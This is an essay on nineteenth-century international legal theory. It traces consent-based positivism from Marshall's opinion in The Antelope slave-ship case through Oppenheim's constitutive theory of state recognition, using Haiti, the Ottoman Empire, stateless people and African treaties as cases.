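In March 1820 a privateer with a largely American crew seized the *Antelope*, a Spanish slave ship, off the African coast and later added captives from American and Portuguese vessels. An American revenue cutter stopped the ship near Florida that summer and took it to Savannah, Georgia. The vice-consuls of Spain and Portugal claimed the captives as the property of Spanish and Portuguese subjects, while the United States argued that they were free.

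In his 1825 opinion for the Supreme Court, Chief Justice John Marshall granted that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, since everyone has a natural right to the fruits of his own labour. But he thought that a jurist, unlike a moralist, had to go by general usage: "That which has received the assent of all must be the law of all." Victors had enslaved their prisoners since antiquity. Christian nations had given this up in their own wars, but Marshall believed it was still the law in Africa, and Europeans and Americans had been buying African prisoners for nearly two centuries without censure. From this he concluded that every nation had acquired a right to take part in the trade.

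He then argued that a nation could lose that right only by consent, because all nations held it by the consent of all. Nations are perfectly equal, so Russia cannot make law for Geneva, or Britain for Spain. The trade therefore remained lawful for the subjects of any government that had not forbidden it.

This makes a bad law very hard to get rid of. Once every government has permitted something, any one of them can keep it lawful for its own subjects by refusing to give it up. It is also unclear whose assent makes up "the assent of all". Marshall looked to the usages of "that portion of the world" to which the jurist belongs, which for him meant Europe and America. He mentioned African practice only to explain how the captives had become slaves. He did not ask whether African rulers had agreed to the general rule, and the captives had not agreed to any of it.

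### What happened to the captives

SlaveVoyages, a database of slaving voyages, records that 331 people left Africa on the *Antelope* and that 258 reached Savannah. About 65 per cent of them were children. The privateer had taken twenty-five from an American ship, and American law entitled those twenty-five to freedom, but nobody knew which ones they were. About a third of all the captives had died, so the circuit court reduced the number to sixteen and had them chosen by lot. Rothman (2015), reviewing *Dark Places of the Earth*, Jonathan Bryant's history of the ship, writes that more than 200 Africans had to attend the drawing in July 1821. The court divided the other captives between the Spanish and Portuguese claimants.

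In 1825 the Supreme Court's judges split evenly on whether to return anyone to the Spaniards, which left that part of the lower court's order standing. But Marshall demanded proof of how many people the Spaniards could claim, and cut their share from 166 to 93, with a further reduction for deaths. He rejected the Portuguese claim because no Portuguese owner had come forward in five years, and he suspected that the real owner came from another country and did not dare to say so. *International Norms and Politics* suggests that Marshall was trying to satisfy two audiences. He told the South that the slave trade was lawful, then read the evidence in the way that released the most people.

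The following year the Supreme Court of the United States, in *The Antelope* (1826), ruled that the Spaniards must prove which captives were theirs. Deaths had by then reduced their share to fifty. Trimble's opinion in *The Antelope* (1827), which closed the case, describes the proof. Grondona, a former officer of the ship and one of the men who had bought the captives, had gone to see about fifty of them at work on Savannah's fortifications. He made signs and spoke to them, and they generally seemed to know him. Grondona had since disappeared, but the man who had employed the captives picked out thirty-four in front of the courthouse, and witnesses pointed out five more whom Grondona had recognised elsewhere. On this evidence the court awarded the Spanish claimants thirty-nine people as property.

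The Zinn Education Project gives the final count as 120 dead, 39 enslaved, 120 sent to Liberia and 2 unaccounted for. The total of 281 is close to the number on board when the cutter seized the ship. Deaths before the landing in Savannah may explain some of the difference from the SlaveVoyages figure. During the years of litigation, the marshal holding the captives put the strongest to work on his own plantation while billing the government for their care. The National Archives' *The Antelope* reports that American slave owners bought the captives whom the court had not freed. It adds that the money went to the Spanish and Portuguese claimants, although the court had rejected the Portuguese claim.

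The others sailed on the *Norfolk*, which reached Monrovia in July 1827. The ship's list in the *Roll of Emigrants That Have Been Sent to the Colony of Liberia* has about 140 names and does not show which people came from the *Antelope*. Many of the people listed are called Morell, Habersham or Berrian. John Morel was the marshal in Savannah, Richard Habersham had argued for the captives' freedom, and John Berrien had argued for Spain.

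### What Wheaton kept and what he changed

Henry Wheaton was the Supreme Court's reporter when it decided *The Antelope*. He then became a diplomat and wrote *Elements of International Law*, which, according to its American editor, replaced Vattel's treatise in the "cabinets of Christendom". In it, Wheaton cites *Le Louis* and *The Antelope* when he says that the slave trade is neither piracy nor contrary to the law of nations.

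Wheaton nevertheless kept natural law in his definition of the subject. He held that international law consists of the rules that reason deduces, as consonant with justice, from the nature of the society among independent nations, with any modifications established by general consent. His chapter on equality likewise begins with the natural equality of states and then explains how treaties and usage have modified it. For evidence of the actual rules, however, he referred readers to treaties, prize court decisions, government ordinances, diplomatic history and the writers who recorded approved usage.

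Wheaton's view of how far the law of nations reached was close to Ward's. In his first edition (1836), he described the ordinary law of nations as particular to a distinct family of nations. In his view, the Christian nations of Europe and America had one such law, and the Muslim nations of the East had a very different one for their dealings with each other and with Christians.

Wheaton revised the book in the 1840s. The new version has a section on August Wilhelm Heffter, a Berlin jurist whose treatise came out in 1844. Heffter based the law of nations on reciprocal will. In his view, a nation that joins the general society of nations thereby accepts its common law, and keeps it because it expects the others to do the same. Wheaton still limited public law, with slight exceptions, to the civilized and Christian peoples of Europe and those of European origin. He now added that Muslim and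 pagan nations were starting to give up their own usages for those of Christendom. He mentioned Turkey, whose independence had become a subject of European treaties, and China, which he said Western powers had compelled to abandon its hostility to commerce and acknowledge other nations as equals.

Compulsion fits awkwardly in a theory that relies on consent. Lawyers of the time generally held that a treaty bound a defeated state even if it had signed under threat, since otherwise few peace treaties could have been relied on. So a state could become subject to international law through a coerced agreement that no court would have enforced between two merchants.

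### The answer to Austin

None of this answered Austin's objection that rules between states are only "positive morality" because no superior commands them. Collecting more treaties did not help, because Austin accepted that states followed rules and disputed only whether those rules were law.

William Manning replied in 1839, in the first systematic English textbook on the law of nations, that natural law is the will of God, who is everybody's superior. He held that positive law drew its authority from this divine law. Robert Phillimore, whose commentaries began to appear in 1854, held that heathen states also had duties under natural law. Religious arguments of this kind lasted in Britain until the last decades of the century, and *From utopia to apologia* (Schütze 2019) dates the real triumph of positivism to after the First World War.

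A second reply came from Germany, where Friedrich Carl von Savigny had taught that law grows out of a people's shared convictions before any legislator writes it down. British jurists, beginning with James Reddie around 1850, applied this to nations. They argued that if law needs a society rather than a sovereign, and states form a society, then states can have law. For John Westlake, to say that there is international law was to say that there is a society of states. He traced the law's rules to custom and reason, and thought that a rule could bind a state without proof that that state had ever assented to it.

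William Edward Hall made consent central to international law in his 1880 treatise. He reasoned that no person or body has authority to make law for independent states, so a state is subject only to the rules it has accepted, and the lawyer's job is to find national acts that prove acceptance. Thomas Lawrence added, as a principle of method, that the question of what the rules are must be kept strictly separate from the question of whether they are good. Scott and Marshall had already made this separation as judges, though with regret.

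Consent doesn't supply the superior that Austin's definition of law required, so Hall and the others also had to reject that definition as too narrow. Their objection was fair, because the definition forced Austin to class much of constitutional law, the part meant to limit the sovereign, as morality, which few lawyers would accept. Oppenheim later defined law as the rules that a community, by common consent, allows external power to enforce. He argued that states did enforce their rules, by helping themselves and one another, so international law was law, though weak.

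### Jellinek and Triepel

German jurists wanted to know how a sovereign will could be under a legal duty. In an 1880 book on the legal nature of treaties, Georg Jellinek started from domestic law. He thought that a statute binds the state that enacts it as well as its officials, even though nobody stands above the state. A sovereign can therefore limit itself towards its own citizens, and he reasoned that it can do the same towards other states by making a treaty.

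The problem with self-limitation is that a state can apparently remove a limit it has imposed on itself. Jellinek replied that a state does not choose its purposes at random. It needs to deal with other states, and it could not do so if its promises meant nothing. But he also held that international law exists for the sake of states, and that a treaty must yield when a state's most important purposes are at stake. Because the state itself would normally decide when that was so, Jellinek's theory is weakest when another state most needs the promise.

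Heinrich Triepel tried to close this gap in 1899. He distinguished an ordinary contract from a *Vereinbarung*, a union of wills. The parties to a sale want opposite things, one the money and the other the goods, whereas the states that agreed in 1856 to abolish privateering all wanted the same thing. Triepel argued that in such cases the separate wills merge into a common will, which is the source of international law. Custom works the same way, except that the agreement is tacit. A state cannot repeal the common will by itself, because that will also belongs to the other states, but the state is not subject to a foreign will either, because it helped form the common one.

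Triepel's answer is ingenious, but he seems to assume what he needs to prove. If one of the states changes its mind about privateers, it no longer shares the will that the others still have in common. To say that it must keep to the common will anyway, Triepel needs a rule that past agreement still binds a state after it changes its mind. He conceded that the ultimate reason why the common will binds is not a legal one.

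### Why does consent bind?

Any theory that derives all international law from agreement has difficulty explaining why states must keep their agreements. Suppose state A promises state B not to fish in a certain bay, and then fishes there. When B objects that A agreed, A can ask which rule requires it to keep agreements. If B answers that states have agreed to keep their agreements, A can ask why it must keep that agreement.

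Oppenheim said that treaties bind because a rule of custom requires states to keep them. But he also held that custom rests on common consent, which leaves open why consent binds. Hart later explained why consent cannot be the final basis of obligation. Words count as a promise only if a rule already exists under which people can bind themselves by saying them, and no promise can create that rule.

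Natural lawyers can easily explain why treaties bind, since Grotius and Pufendorf thought that nature requires people to keep their word. A positivist who borrowed this one rule and derived everything else from consent would struggle to explain why reason can establish that promises bind but not that one must not enslave people. Story believed roughly that reason does establish the rule against slavery, and Marshall refused to apply it.

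The better positivist reply is that every legal system has the same problem. A statute binds because the constitution authorises it, and the constitution binds, in the end, because judges and officials accept it. In the 1920s the Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti treated the rule that states must keep their agreements as an assumption that legal argument could use but not prove. This preserves positivism as a method but gives up its boldest claim, because even if states still make all the particular rules by agreement, at least one rule binds them whether they agree to it or not.

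### States that arrive late

Hart's example of a newly independent state, bound by custom it had no say in making, was already a problem for the nineteenth-century consent theory. Kent wrote that when the United States left the British empire, it "became subject to" the rules that reason, morality and custom had established in Europe. He did not say that it had chosen to accept them. But in 1781 Congress had professed obedience to the law of nations "according to the general usages of Europe", so a positivist could answer that the new state had consented in writing.

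Most new states made no such declaration, and for them positivists relied on tacit consent. Like Heffter, Oppenheim held that a state that entered the family of nations thereby accepted its law. It had to accept the law as a whole and could not later withdraw from any single rule. Not every member had to agree to every rule, because Oppenheim defined common consent as the consent of so overwhelming a majority that the dissenters were of no importance.

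Marshall thought that no nation could lose a right except by its own consent. Under Oppenheim's version of consent, a large enough majority could have outlawed the slave trade over the objections of Spain and Portugal. This resembles Vitoria's view that most of mankind could make a rule for everyone, although Oppenheim counted only the members of the family of nations. Oppenheim still called this consent, but it was closer to majority opinion, and a state in the minority could reasonably object to the term.

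Tacit consent also means little unless a state can refuse. Suppose state C, the breakaway province, announces that it accepts every rule except the one protecting ambassadors. If C may do this, it can imprison B's envoy without breaking any law. Oppenheim would say that C cannot enter on those terms. C must then choose between accepting rules others have written and staying outside, where it has no rights under their law. Most governments would accept, but mainly because the alternative is so bad.

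C's acceptance would not be enough to make it a member either. If states have only the duties they have agreed to, the existing members owe C nothing until they agree to treat it as one of themselves. A jurist who holds this view has to say what counts as their agreement.

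## How did recognition come to be seen as creating legal personality?

Oppenheim (1905) argued in *International Law* that a new state could join the family of nations only if existing members agreed by recognising it, and that it had no legal personality until they did. Earlier writers had hardly discussed the recognition of states, because they did not think a state needed anyone's permission to have rights.

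### Sovereignty from within

Most writers before the late eighteenth century held that a people became sovereign by governing itself. Vattel thought that even a state that paid tribute to a stronger neighbour remained fully sovereign. Foreign princes might refuse to deal with a new government, but their recognition added nothing to its legal position.

When princes did argue about recognition, it was often over titles. Peter the Great called himself emperor from 1721, and several courts refused to use the title for more than twenty years, though none of them doubted that Russia was a state. *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* finds that English jurists also used the word loosely. In 1650 Richard Zouche mentioned the recognition of kings, titles and free peoples, but only in passing. The lawyer James Mackintosh did not include recognition in the long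 list of topics he published for his 1799 lectures on the law of nations.

The Dutch revolt came closest to raising the modern question. The Dutch declared their independence from Spain in 1581, but Spain did not formally accept it until 1648. In the meantime, the Holy Roman Emperor suggested that only Spain could give them full sovereignty. England and France did not wait for Spain's acceptance before allying with the Dutch in 1596. When Grotius defended the seizure of the *Santa Catarina*, his client's charter came from a state whose people Spain still regarded as rebels.

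German jurists began to debate recognition as a subject of its own in the 1760s. By then the pope and the emperor had lost most of their power to decide who was a lawful ruler, so princes had to judge one another's claims. The American Revolution soon presented a harder case than a disputed claim to a throne.

### The United States, 1778 to 1783

In February 1778 France made treaties of commerce and alliance with the Americans. The French ambassador then told the British government that the United States were in full possession of the independence they had declared in 1776. He claimed only that they were independent in fact, not that the colonists had been right to rebel. Britain withdrew its ambassador, and the two countries were soon at war. The historian Edward Gibbon wrote the official British reply, which accused France of helping rebels while professing friendship.

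Britain and France were arguing about whether France had wronged Britain, not about whether the Americans had rights. Recognition therefore became a legal problem mainly because it might injure the parent state. Oppenheim (1912) still discusses it partly in this way in the second edition of *International Law*. He calls the French recognition of 1778 precipitate and says premature recognition violates the parent state's dignity. Once Britain had recognised American independence in 1782, other states could do so without giving offence.

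In the peace treaty of 1783, the king acknowledged the United States to be free, sovereign and independent, and gave up his claims to govern them. The acknowledgement suggests that independence already existed, although giving up the claims suggests that the king still had something to give up. Americans stressed the acknowledgement. According to Wheaton, the treaty recognized independence rather than granting it, so the American states had been internally sovereign since July 1776. The US Supreme Court had taken the same view in 1808, which meant that laws New Jersey had passed during the war were the laws of a sovereign state, regardless of Britain's view at the time.

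### Spanish America, 1822 to 1825

Spain's American colonies began to break away in 1810, and for more than a decade no major power recognised them. In 1818 John Quincy Adams, the American secretary of state, told President Monroe that people fighting for independence had a *right* to demand acknowledgement from neutrals once their independence was a fact and the other side had no real hope of recovering its dominion. The United States began to recognise the new republics in 1822.

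In 1824, City of London merchants who wanted to trade with the new republics petitioned Parliament. Mackintosh, now an MP, presented the petition and distinguished two meanings of recognition. In the technical sense, he said, a former sovereign recognises a country by explicitly acknowledging its independence. Only Spain could recognise Colombia in this sense, since Britain had never governed it and had no claim to give up. But Britain could recognise Colombia "virtually", through practical measures that implied its independence. On this view, Britain would neither grant independence nor decide whether Spain had once had a good title.

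The foreign secretary, George Canning, decided to make commercial treaties with several of the republics, and Spain protested. In March 1825 Canning replied that every political community had to answer to others for the conduct of its people. If Spain still owned these countries, it would have to answer for acts it could no longer control. If nobody owned or recognised them, their inhabitants would be answerable to no one, or else foreigners would have to treat them as pirates. Canning's argument relies on other states' need to hold somebody responsible, and it makes recognition follow from an existing fact.

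Austria, Russia and Prussia wanted a different test. After the revolutions of 1820 in Spain and Naples, they refused to recognise reforms that did not come from a monarch. Frederick Eden, an English barrister, objected in 1823 that this gave rulers a say over other nations' constitutions. British writers generally followed Eden and asked only whether a government was in control, not whether it was legitimate.

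Robert Phillimore turned the practice into a rule in the 1850s. A foreign state could formally recognise a breakaway province once the parent state had in practice stopped fighting and the new state had consolidated itself. The new state needed a government that its people acknowledged and that could answer to foreigners for their conduct. If it had one, the parent state's refusal was not a legitimate bar to recognition. In the 1860s William Harcourt wrote more bluntly to *The Times* about the American Civil War that "the only real test of independence is final success".

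All these rules were about recognising a state too early. Adams thought a successful new state had a right to recognition, but the others mostly said when foreign governments *could* recognise it, and said much less about what happened if those governments refused.

### Haiti

The people of Haiti, most of them formerly enslaved, defeated the army Napoleon had sent to restore French rule and declared independence on 1 January 1804. By Phillimore's later test, they had a strong case for recognition well before 1825. France never reconquered Haiti. The country did split into two rival states for more than a decade, which gave foreign governments some reason to wait, but a single government ruled all of it from 1820.

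In July 1825 a French envoy arrived in Haiti with fourteen warships and an ordinance in which King Charles X conceded independence to the inhabitants. In return, they had to halve the customs duties on French trade and pay 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists, whose losses included the people they had enslaved. President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted. Haiti had to borrow from French bankers to pay the first instalment, and in 1838 France cut the balance of the compensation to 60 million francs.

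The wording of the ordinance implies that Haiti was still French in 1825 and that Charles was giving it away. If Haiti was already a state, as the Haitians thought, he could only give up a claim and remove a threat. Mackintosh's technical meaning of recognition fits this second reading better than Oppenheim's does. Haiti was buying security from its former ruler. The high price shows how dangerous France was and is not evidence that Haiti lacked legal personality before it paid.

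The United States is a better test of what non-recognition means, because it had never governed Haiti and had no claim to give up. Once France accepted Haitian independence, Americans could no longer say that recognising it would offend France, but they waited another thirty-seven years. In 1826 Senator Thomas Hart Benton of Missouri explained that the United States bought Haiti's coffee but exchanged no consuls or ministers with it, because displaying the results of a successful slave revolt in eleven states would threaten their peace. Congress authorised diplomatic relations in June 1862, after most senators and representatives from the Southern slave states had left to join the Confederacy.

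Oppenheim was confident that states could not withhold recognition for long, because without it they could have no dealings with the new state and would harm their own interests. Haiti is a strong counterexample, because American merchants did good business there without recognition. Their trade made it easier for the American government to keep refusing, since refusal did little harm to American interests.

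Non-recognition may have done Haiti more harm in the dispute over Navassa, a small, guano-rich island off its coast. In 1857 an American claimed the island under a statute covering islands outside the lawful jurisdiction of any other government. Haiti protested that the island was its own. On a strict constitutive theory, an unrecognised Haiti could have no jurisdiction that the United States had to respect, so its protest would fail without any inquiry into who had used or governed the island. American officials treated Navassa as abandoned and kept it, without relying on this argument.

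### Hegel's completed state and Wheaton's two sovereignties

In the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel argues that a state is not fully an individual without relations to other states, just as a human being is not fully a person without relations to other persons. A state's authority over its own people is partly its own affair, but it is complete only when other states recognise it. Each of those states has to judge whether to do so, and each must be recognised in return.

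Hegel adds an anecdote about Napoleon, who said before the peace of Campo Formio in 1797 that the French Republic needed recognition no more than the sun did. Hegel took him to mean that the republic's strength guaranteed others would recognise it, whether or not they said so. On this account, a powerful state can compel recognition because others cannot ignore it, while Haiti, though just as independent, has to ask for it.

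When Hegel said that recognition completes a state, he was explaining what it is for a state to be fully real. His account does not settle what other states may do to an unrecognized one, such as whether a foreign navy may seize its ships. Lawyers needed to know which powers a state had before recognition and which it acquired afterwards.

Wheaton distinguished internal from external sovereignty. In his view, internal sovereignty needs no recognition, so a new state's marriages, taxes and courts are valid from the start. A state that keeps to its own territory and citizens can do without recognition, but one that wants a full share in the society of nations needs the other states to accept it. Each of them is free to refuse but must take the consequences. Until they all accept it, the new state can exercise its external sovereignty only towards those that have.

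The American constitution showed that internal and external sovereignty could be held by different bodies. Only the Union could make treaties or go to war, so Wheaton concluded that it alone had external sovereignty, however much internal sovereignty Virginia or New York had kept.

In the invented case where A has recognised state C and B has not, the division means that C's laws on land and inheritance are valid and that A must treat C as a sovereign. It is less clear whether B may take C's ships on the high seas. C might still have a right to be left alone if its external sovereignty is merely incomplete, but if it has no external sovereignty towards B, it has no complaint of its own.

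Neither Phillimore nor Travers Twiss, who published his treatise in 1861, tried to resolve this. Twiss thought that a nation was independent before anyone recognised it, but that it needed recognition to enter the "fellowship of Nations" on equal terms. He thought other nations could give or refuse recognition as they judged prudent. By the 1880s James Lorimer had made recognition the foundation of international law, although as a natural lawyer he thought that some communities had a right to it.

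### Oppenheim's argument

Oppenheim removed this uncertainty. He agreed with Wheaton that a state could exist without recognition. But he held that international law took no notice of it until recognition came, so that a state became an international person "through recognition only and exclusively". His argument has roughly these steps, the fifth of which he leaves unstated:

1. The law of nations rests on the common consent of the civilized states.
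2. Statehood alone therefore does not make a community a member of the family of nations.
3. No new state has a right to recognition, and no existing state has a duty to give it.
4. Before recognition, a new state cannot claim any of the rights that members have against one another.
5. To be an international person is to hold such rights.
6. So a state becomes an international person through recognition alone.

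He adds that if new states entered the family of nations by right, it would be hard to see what recognition was for.

From the same basis in consent, Oppenheim derived three conditions for admitting a new member:

- It must be a civilized state in constant intercourse with the existing members.
- It must agree, expressly or tacitly, to follow international law in its future conduct.
- The existing members must agree, expressly or tacitly, to receive it.

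He thought the last two too obvious to need comment. On the first, he explained that the civilization did not have to be Christian. A state and its people only had to be able to understand the principles of international law and act on them, because members could not apply those principles to a state unable to apply them in return.

The conclusion and the conditions are the same in both editions. According to *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought*, the 1905 text listed Persia, Siam, China, Korea and Abyssinia as states whose membership was doubtful. The 1912 text added Morocco and dropped Korea, because Japan had annexed it in 1910. Oppenheim now cited Korea as an example of a state that had merged into another voluntarily. He wrote that Japan's example showed the remaining states that their full admission depended "entirely upon their own efforts", although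 under his own third condition it also depended on the members.

The argument is attractive because it fits both a theory in which states owe only what they have agreed to owe and much of what governments did. The United States, for example, long refused to recognise Haiti, and few other governments treated this as a breach of law. Oppenheim wrote in his 1905 preface that he meant to present the law as it was and not as it ought to be, and he could fairly say that foreign ministries treated recognition as a matter of policy.

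But step 2 does not show that each newcomer needs individual approval, since states could have accepted a general rule of admission. Oppenheim held that recognition by one state does not bind another, so forty states could recognise C and B would still owe it nothing. This is surprising, because in his theory an overwhelming majority can make a rule for everyone, and one might expect it to be able to admit a member for everyone too.

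Step 3 fits awkwardly with Oppenheim's rule against premature recognition. Applying that rule requires knowing when a new state has safely established itself. Oppenheim offers several signs: the rebels have utterly defeated the parent state, or the parent state has stopped trying to subdue them or is plainly unable to. He can consistently say that the law forbids recognition before that point without requiring it afterwards. But then an unrecognised state already has some legal significance, if only to protect the parent state.

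If recognition is a matter of policy, governments may also attach conditions to it. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the powers recognised Romania, Serbia, Montenegro and Bulgaria on condition that they impose no religious disabilities on their people. Oppenheim held that a state that accepted such a condition had a legal duty to keep it. In his theory, the other states could intervene if it broke the condition, but they could not withdraw recognition and so undo the legal personality they had been free to create.

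Step 4 of Oppenheim's argument is the weakest. He says that this step is generally agreed, just after reporting that many writers think a new civilized state becomes an international person as soon as it exists. Those writers did agree that a new state could not insist on official relations. But a government can have no duty to send an ambassador to an unrecognized state and still have a duty not to sink its ships. Step 4 assumes that unrecognized states have no rights of the second kind, which is most of what Oppenheim needed to prove.

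As he himself reports, his opponents also had an answer to his question about what recognition is for. They said it was evidence that a state existed and opened the way to official dealings.

The old states of western Europe are a further difficulty for Oppenheim's claim that states become international persons "only and exclusively" through recognition. He calls them original members because the law grew up among them through custom and treaties. They became international persons without any act of recognition, so his claim can be true only of later arrivals. He could reply that the original members recognised one another tacitly as the law developed. But states outside western Europe also had long dealings, which by the same reasoning could count as tacit recognition.

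### Hall's right of entry

W. E. Hall, whom Oppenheim names as an opponent, also based international law on consent, but like Martens he did not make legal personality depend on recognition. He concluded in 1880 that a politically organised community enters the family of states "of right" once it can show the marks of a state. It must control its territory exclusively, conduct its foreign relations independently and in conformity with international law, and seem likely to last.

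Hall conceded that, for practical purposes, a state began with its recognition, because other states had to judge whether it had the necessary marks of statehood and would survive. But he denied that they could withhold recognition once a state had earned it. He thought foreign countries had an obligation to recognise a new state if the parent state's efforts to regain control had become hopeless.

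Hall saw recognition as evidence of a right that the state already had. *Recognition of States*, a later article, argues that declaratory writers are inconsistent because they give a new state rights before recognition but deny that anyone must recognise it. This criticism largely does not apply to Hall, since he accepted an obligation to recognise new states.

There was no court to decide whether C had earned recognition, so B could always claim to doubt that C would last. But under Hall's rule, B can properly give only reasons that concern C's condition. Benton's reason for refusing to recognise Haiti was what enslaved people in the United States might think if they saw a Haitian ambassador. Oppenheim's theory treated this as a political choice that the law left open, but under Hall's it was no excuse if Haiti counted as a civilized state. Oppenheim himself listed Haiti among the Christian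 states that had grown up outside Europe.

That proviso mattered because Hall's right of entry did not extend to every independent people. He was thinking chiefly of states that broke away from existing members, as Belgium had from the Netherlands in 1830. He thought only the heirs of European civilization could be presumed to live under international law. Other countries had to accept the whole of that law through a formal act that left no room for misunderstanding, and at least some existing members had to acquiesce. For Siam or Persia, his theory was therefore much closer to Oppenheim's than the phrase "of right" suggests.

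### The Ottoman Empire and the Treaty of Paris

The Ottoman Empire fought in the Crimean War as the ally of Britain and France against Russia. In Article 7 of the peace treaty signed at Paris in March 1856, the other parties declared the Ottoman government admitted to the advantages of the public law and concert of Europe, and promised to respect the empire's independence and territorial integrity. For Oppenheim, this was when international law stopped being a law only between Christian states.

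By 1856 European governments had been making agreements with the Ottomans for centuries. A French king had allied with the sultan against the Habsburgs, and an Ottoman fleet spent the winter of 1543 in the French port of Toulon. England had kept an ambassador in Constantinople since the 1580s. The Habsburgs made peace with the sultan at Zsitvatorok in 1606 and at Karlowitz in 1699, and Russia did so at Küçük Kaynarca in 1774.

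These facts are a problem for Oppenheim because he holds that a state tacitly recognises another when it exchanges envoys or makes a treaty with it. By that test, European states had recognised the Ottoman Empire long before the Treaty of Paris, so the treaty could not have made it a legal person. He explains the late date by saying that Christian and Muslim nations had been in perpetual enmity in earlier centuries, which is hard to reconcile with the fleet at Toulon.

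He could have defended his position better by saying of the Ottomans before 1856 what he thought of states such as China and Siam, that they were within the family of nations for some purposes and outside it for others. But personality would then come in degrees, and a state could acquire much of it through ordinary dealings without formal admission. The Treaty of Paris would have enlarged the empire's existing legal position rather than created it.

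The Ottoman Empire made peace with Russia as a party to the same treaty that admitted it, which is hard to explain if it had no legal personality until Article 7 took effect. Britain and France had also allied with it in 1854, promising to help defend the sultan's territory. Even if the powers recognised the empire by signing the peace treaty with it, that would not explain the earlier alliance.

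Hall's theory explains the treaty more easily, because he required states outside European civilization to enter by a formal act, and the treaty was one. The period before the treaty is harder to explain. The Ottoman Empire had governed a large territory for centuries and conducted its own foreign policy, so it had nearly all of Hall's marks of a state, but it lacked European civilization. Hall's theory would therefore give Belgium a right of entry within months of its revolt but deny one to the Ottoman Empire, although Europeans had been making treaties with it for three hundred years.

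British jurists at the time did not think the Treaty of Paris raised a problem about recognition. *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* reports that Phillimore and Twiss treated the Ottoman position as part of the general question of what a state was. Phillimore relied on the empire's extensive treaty relations with European states, and held that it was subject to international law with only the exceptions that circumstances required. Twiss read the treaty as evidence that the Ottomans had accepted their admission to the European family of nations, but he expected their treaty relations with Christian states to remain "extremely anomalous".

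Article 7 can also be read more narrowly. The concert of Europe was the great powers' habit of settling major disputes together, and the Ottomans had not taken part in the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815. The powers may have been admitting the Ottoman Empire, which already had legal rights, to a political arrangement that would help protect those rights. This seems the most natural reading, and it fits both the earlier treaties and the promise to respect Ottoman territory. On this reading, the best-known admission to the family of nations is poor evidence that admission creates legal persons.

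The empire did not clearly meet Oppenheim's first condition either. In a 1912 footnote, Oppenheim wrote that its position was still anomalous because its civilization had not reached the level of the Western states. But those states had admitted it in 1856, when they wanted to keep Russia away from Constantinople. Oppenheim conceded elsewhere that "pressing circumstances" had compelled the Christian states to receive several non-Christian ones. The members' political interests seem to have mattered more than any test of civilization.

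Admission did not give the Ottomans the same rights as the other members. Under older agreements known as the capitulations, European consuls had jurisdiction over many cases involving their own nationals in Ottoman territory. The Ottoman delegate at Paris, Âli Pasha, asked the powers to give up this jurisdiction. They agreed that the matter deserved attention but changed nothing. In 1912, two French merchants in Constantinople could still take a dispute over a debt to the French consul, while two Ottoman merchants in Paris had to go before a French judge.

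## What legal position was left to those who were not recognised?

Oppenheim dealt with states outside the family of nations in one short section of his treatise. He reasoned that because the law of nations rests on its members' consent, it has no rules about how they must treat outsiders. He thought Christian morality ought to govern these dealings, and he admitted that members often behaved in an "arbitrary and barbarous" way. In his view they still broke no law, because they dealt with outsiders at their own discretion.

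Few large states were completely outside the family of nations. China, Siam, Persia, Morocco and Abyssinia exchanged envoys and made treaties, and Oppenheim regarded them as legal persons for those purposes. In other matters, especially war, he thought members could still treat them as they chose. On this view, France owed immunity to a Siamese minister in Paris but had no legal duty to spare Siamese prisoners in a war. The doctrine seems to have been out of date when he published it, because Siam and Persia had already ratified the 1899 Hague convention on land warfare, whose parties promised to follow its rules in wars with one another.

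Peoples whom Europeans did not regard as states were worse off. In Oppenheim's account, a member of the family of nations could not simply occupy a state's land, even if that state had no relations with the family. It had to obtain a cession or conquer the country. This was modest protection, since he accepted conquest followed by annexation as a good title. But if the inhabitants had only what he called a tribal organisation, their land belonged to no state, and a member could acquire it much as it could acquire an empty island. It had to make a settlement, raise a flag or issue a proclamation, and set up some kind of administration. The inhabitants still owned their fields and cattle, because sovereignty is different from ownership, but international law did not stop their new sovereign from confiscating both.

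### Individuals and their nationality

Citizens of member states had no rights of their own under international law either. Oppenheim classed them as objects of this law and held that they benefited from it only through their nationality. If officials in Chile robbed a Belgian merchant and Belgium did not press a claim because it wanted to avoid a quarrel, he had no other remedy in international law.

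The same was true of promises that states made for other people's benefit. In the Peace of Prague of 1866, Prussia promised Austria that it would give northern Schleswig to Denmark if the inhabitants voted for it. Prussia never held the vote. In Oppenheim's view, the inhabitants had no right to one, because Prussia had made the promise to Austria, which released Prussia from it in 1878.

Some of Oppenheim's contemporaries thought individuals could be subjects of international law. Westlake thought pirates must be, since any state may seize and punish them. Other jurists pointed to a 1907 convention that would have let individuals appeal to an international prize court. Oppenheim replied that individuals would have only claims within the court's own organisation, and that calling these rights was loose language. But an owner who could appeal and get his ship back would have most of what people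 ordinarily mean by a right.

Oppenheim also denied that international law guaranteed any "rights of mankind", such as life, liberty or the practice of one's religion. In his view, a government that treated its own subjects badly did not wrong other states unless it had promised those states that it would treat its subjects decently. He gave the Jews in the Russian Empire as an example.

People with no nationality had no state to bring claims on their behalf. Oppenheim compared them to ships sailing without a flag. In practice, most governments treated them more or less like other foreigners, but he found no legal rule against maltreating them "to any extent". A person could quite easily become stateless. A German who stayed abroad for ten years without taking steps to keep his nationality lost it, and a child born in Germany to an unmarried English mother was stateless from birth, because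 neither country's law gave it a nationality.

Romania was recognised in 1878 on condition that it impose no religious disabilities on its subjects. It got around this condition by treating nearly all its Jews as foreigners, though they were not subjects of any other state. They were therefore stateless, and no foreign government could protect them as its own, but Romania still conscripted them into its army. Oppenheim called this a sad example and thought statelessness a blemish in the law. He proposed that states agree on uniform nationality rules so that nobody would be without a nationality.

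### What was a treaty with an African ruler worth?

In the 1880s European agents collected hundreds of treaties from African rulers, mainly so that their governments could show the treaties to rival governments. If a ruler was a legal person, he could cede territory, but he could also refuse, and Europeans would have to respect his refusal. If he was not a legal person, his mark on a treaty transferred no sovereignty, and a rival government had no obvious reason to care about it. European governments wanted these treaties to bind one another without having to admit that African rulers had rights against them.

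Representatives of fourteen governments met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to settle some of their disputes over Africa. The Ottoman Empire, which claimed territory in North Africa, took part, but no ruler from south of the Sahara did. The *General Act of the Conference at Berlin* covers trade and navigation on the Congo and the Niger, the slave trade, and future occupations on the African coast. A power that took new territory on the coast had to notify the other signatories and establish enough authority there to protect existing rights. A power that assumed a new protectorate also had to notify them, but the conference dropped the duty to establish authority in protectorates after Britain objected.

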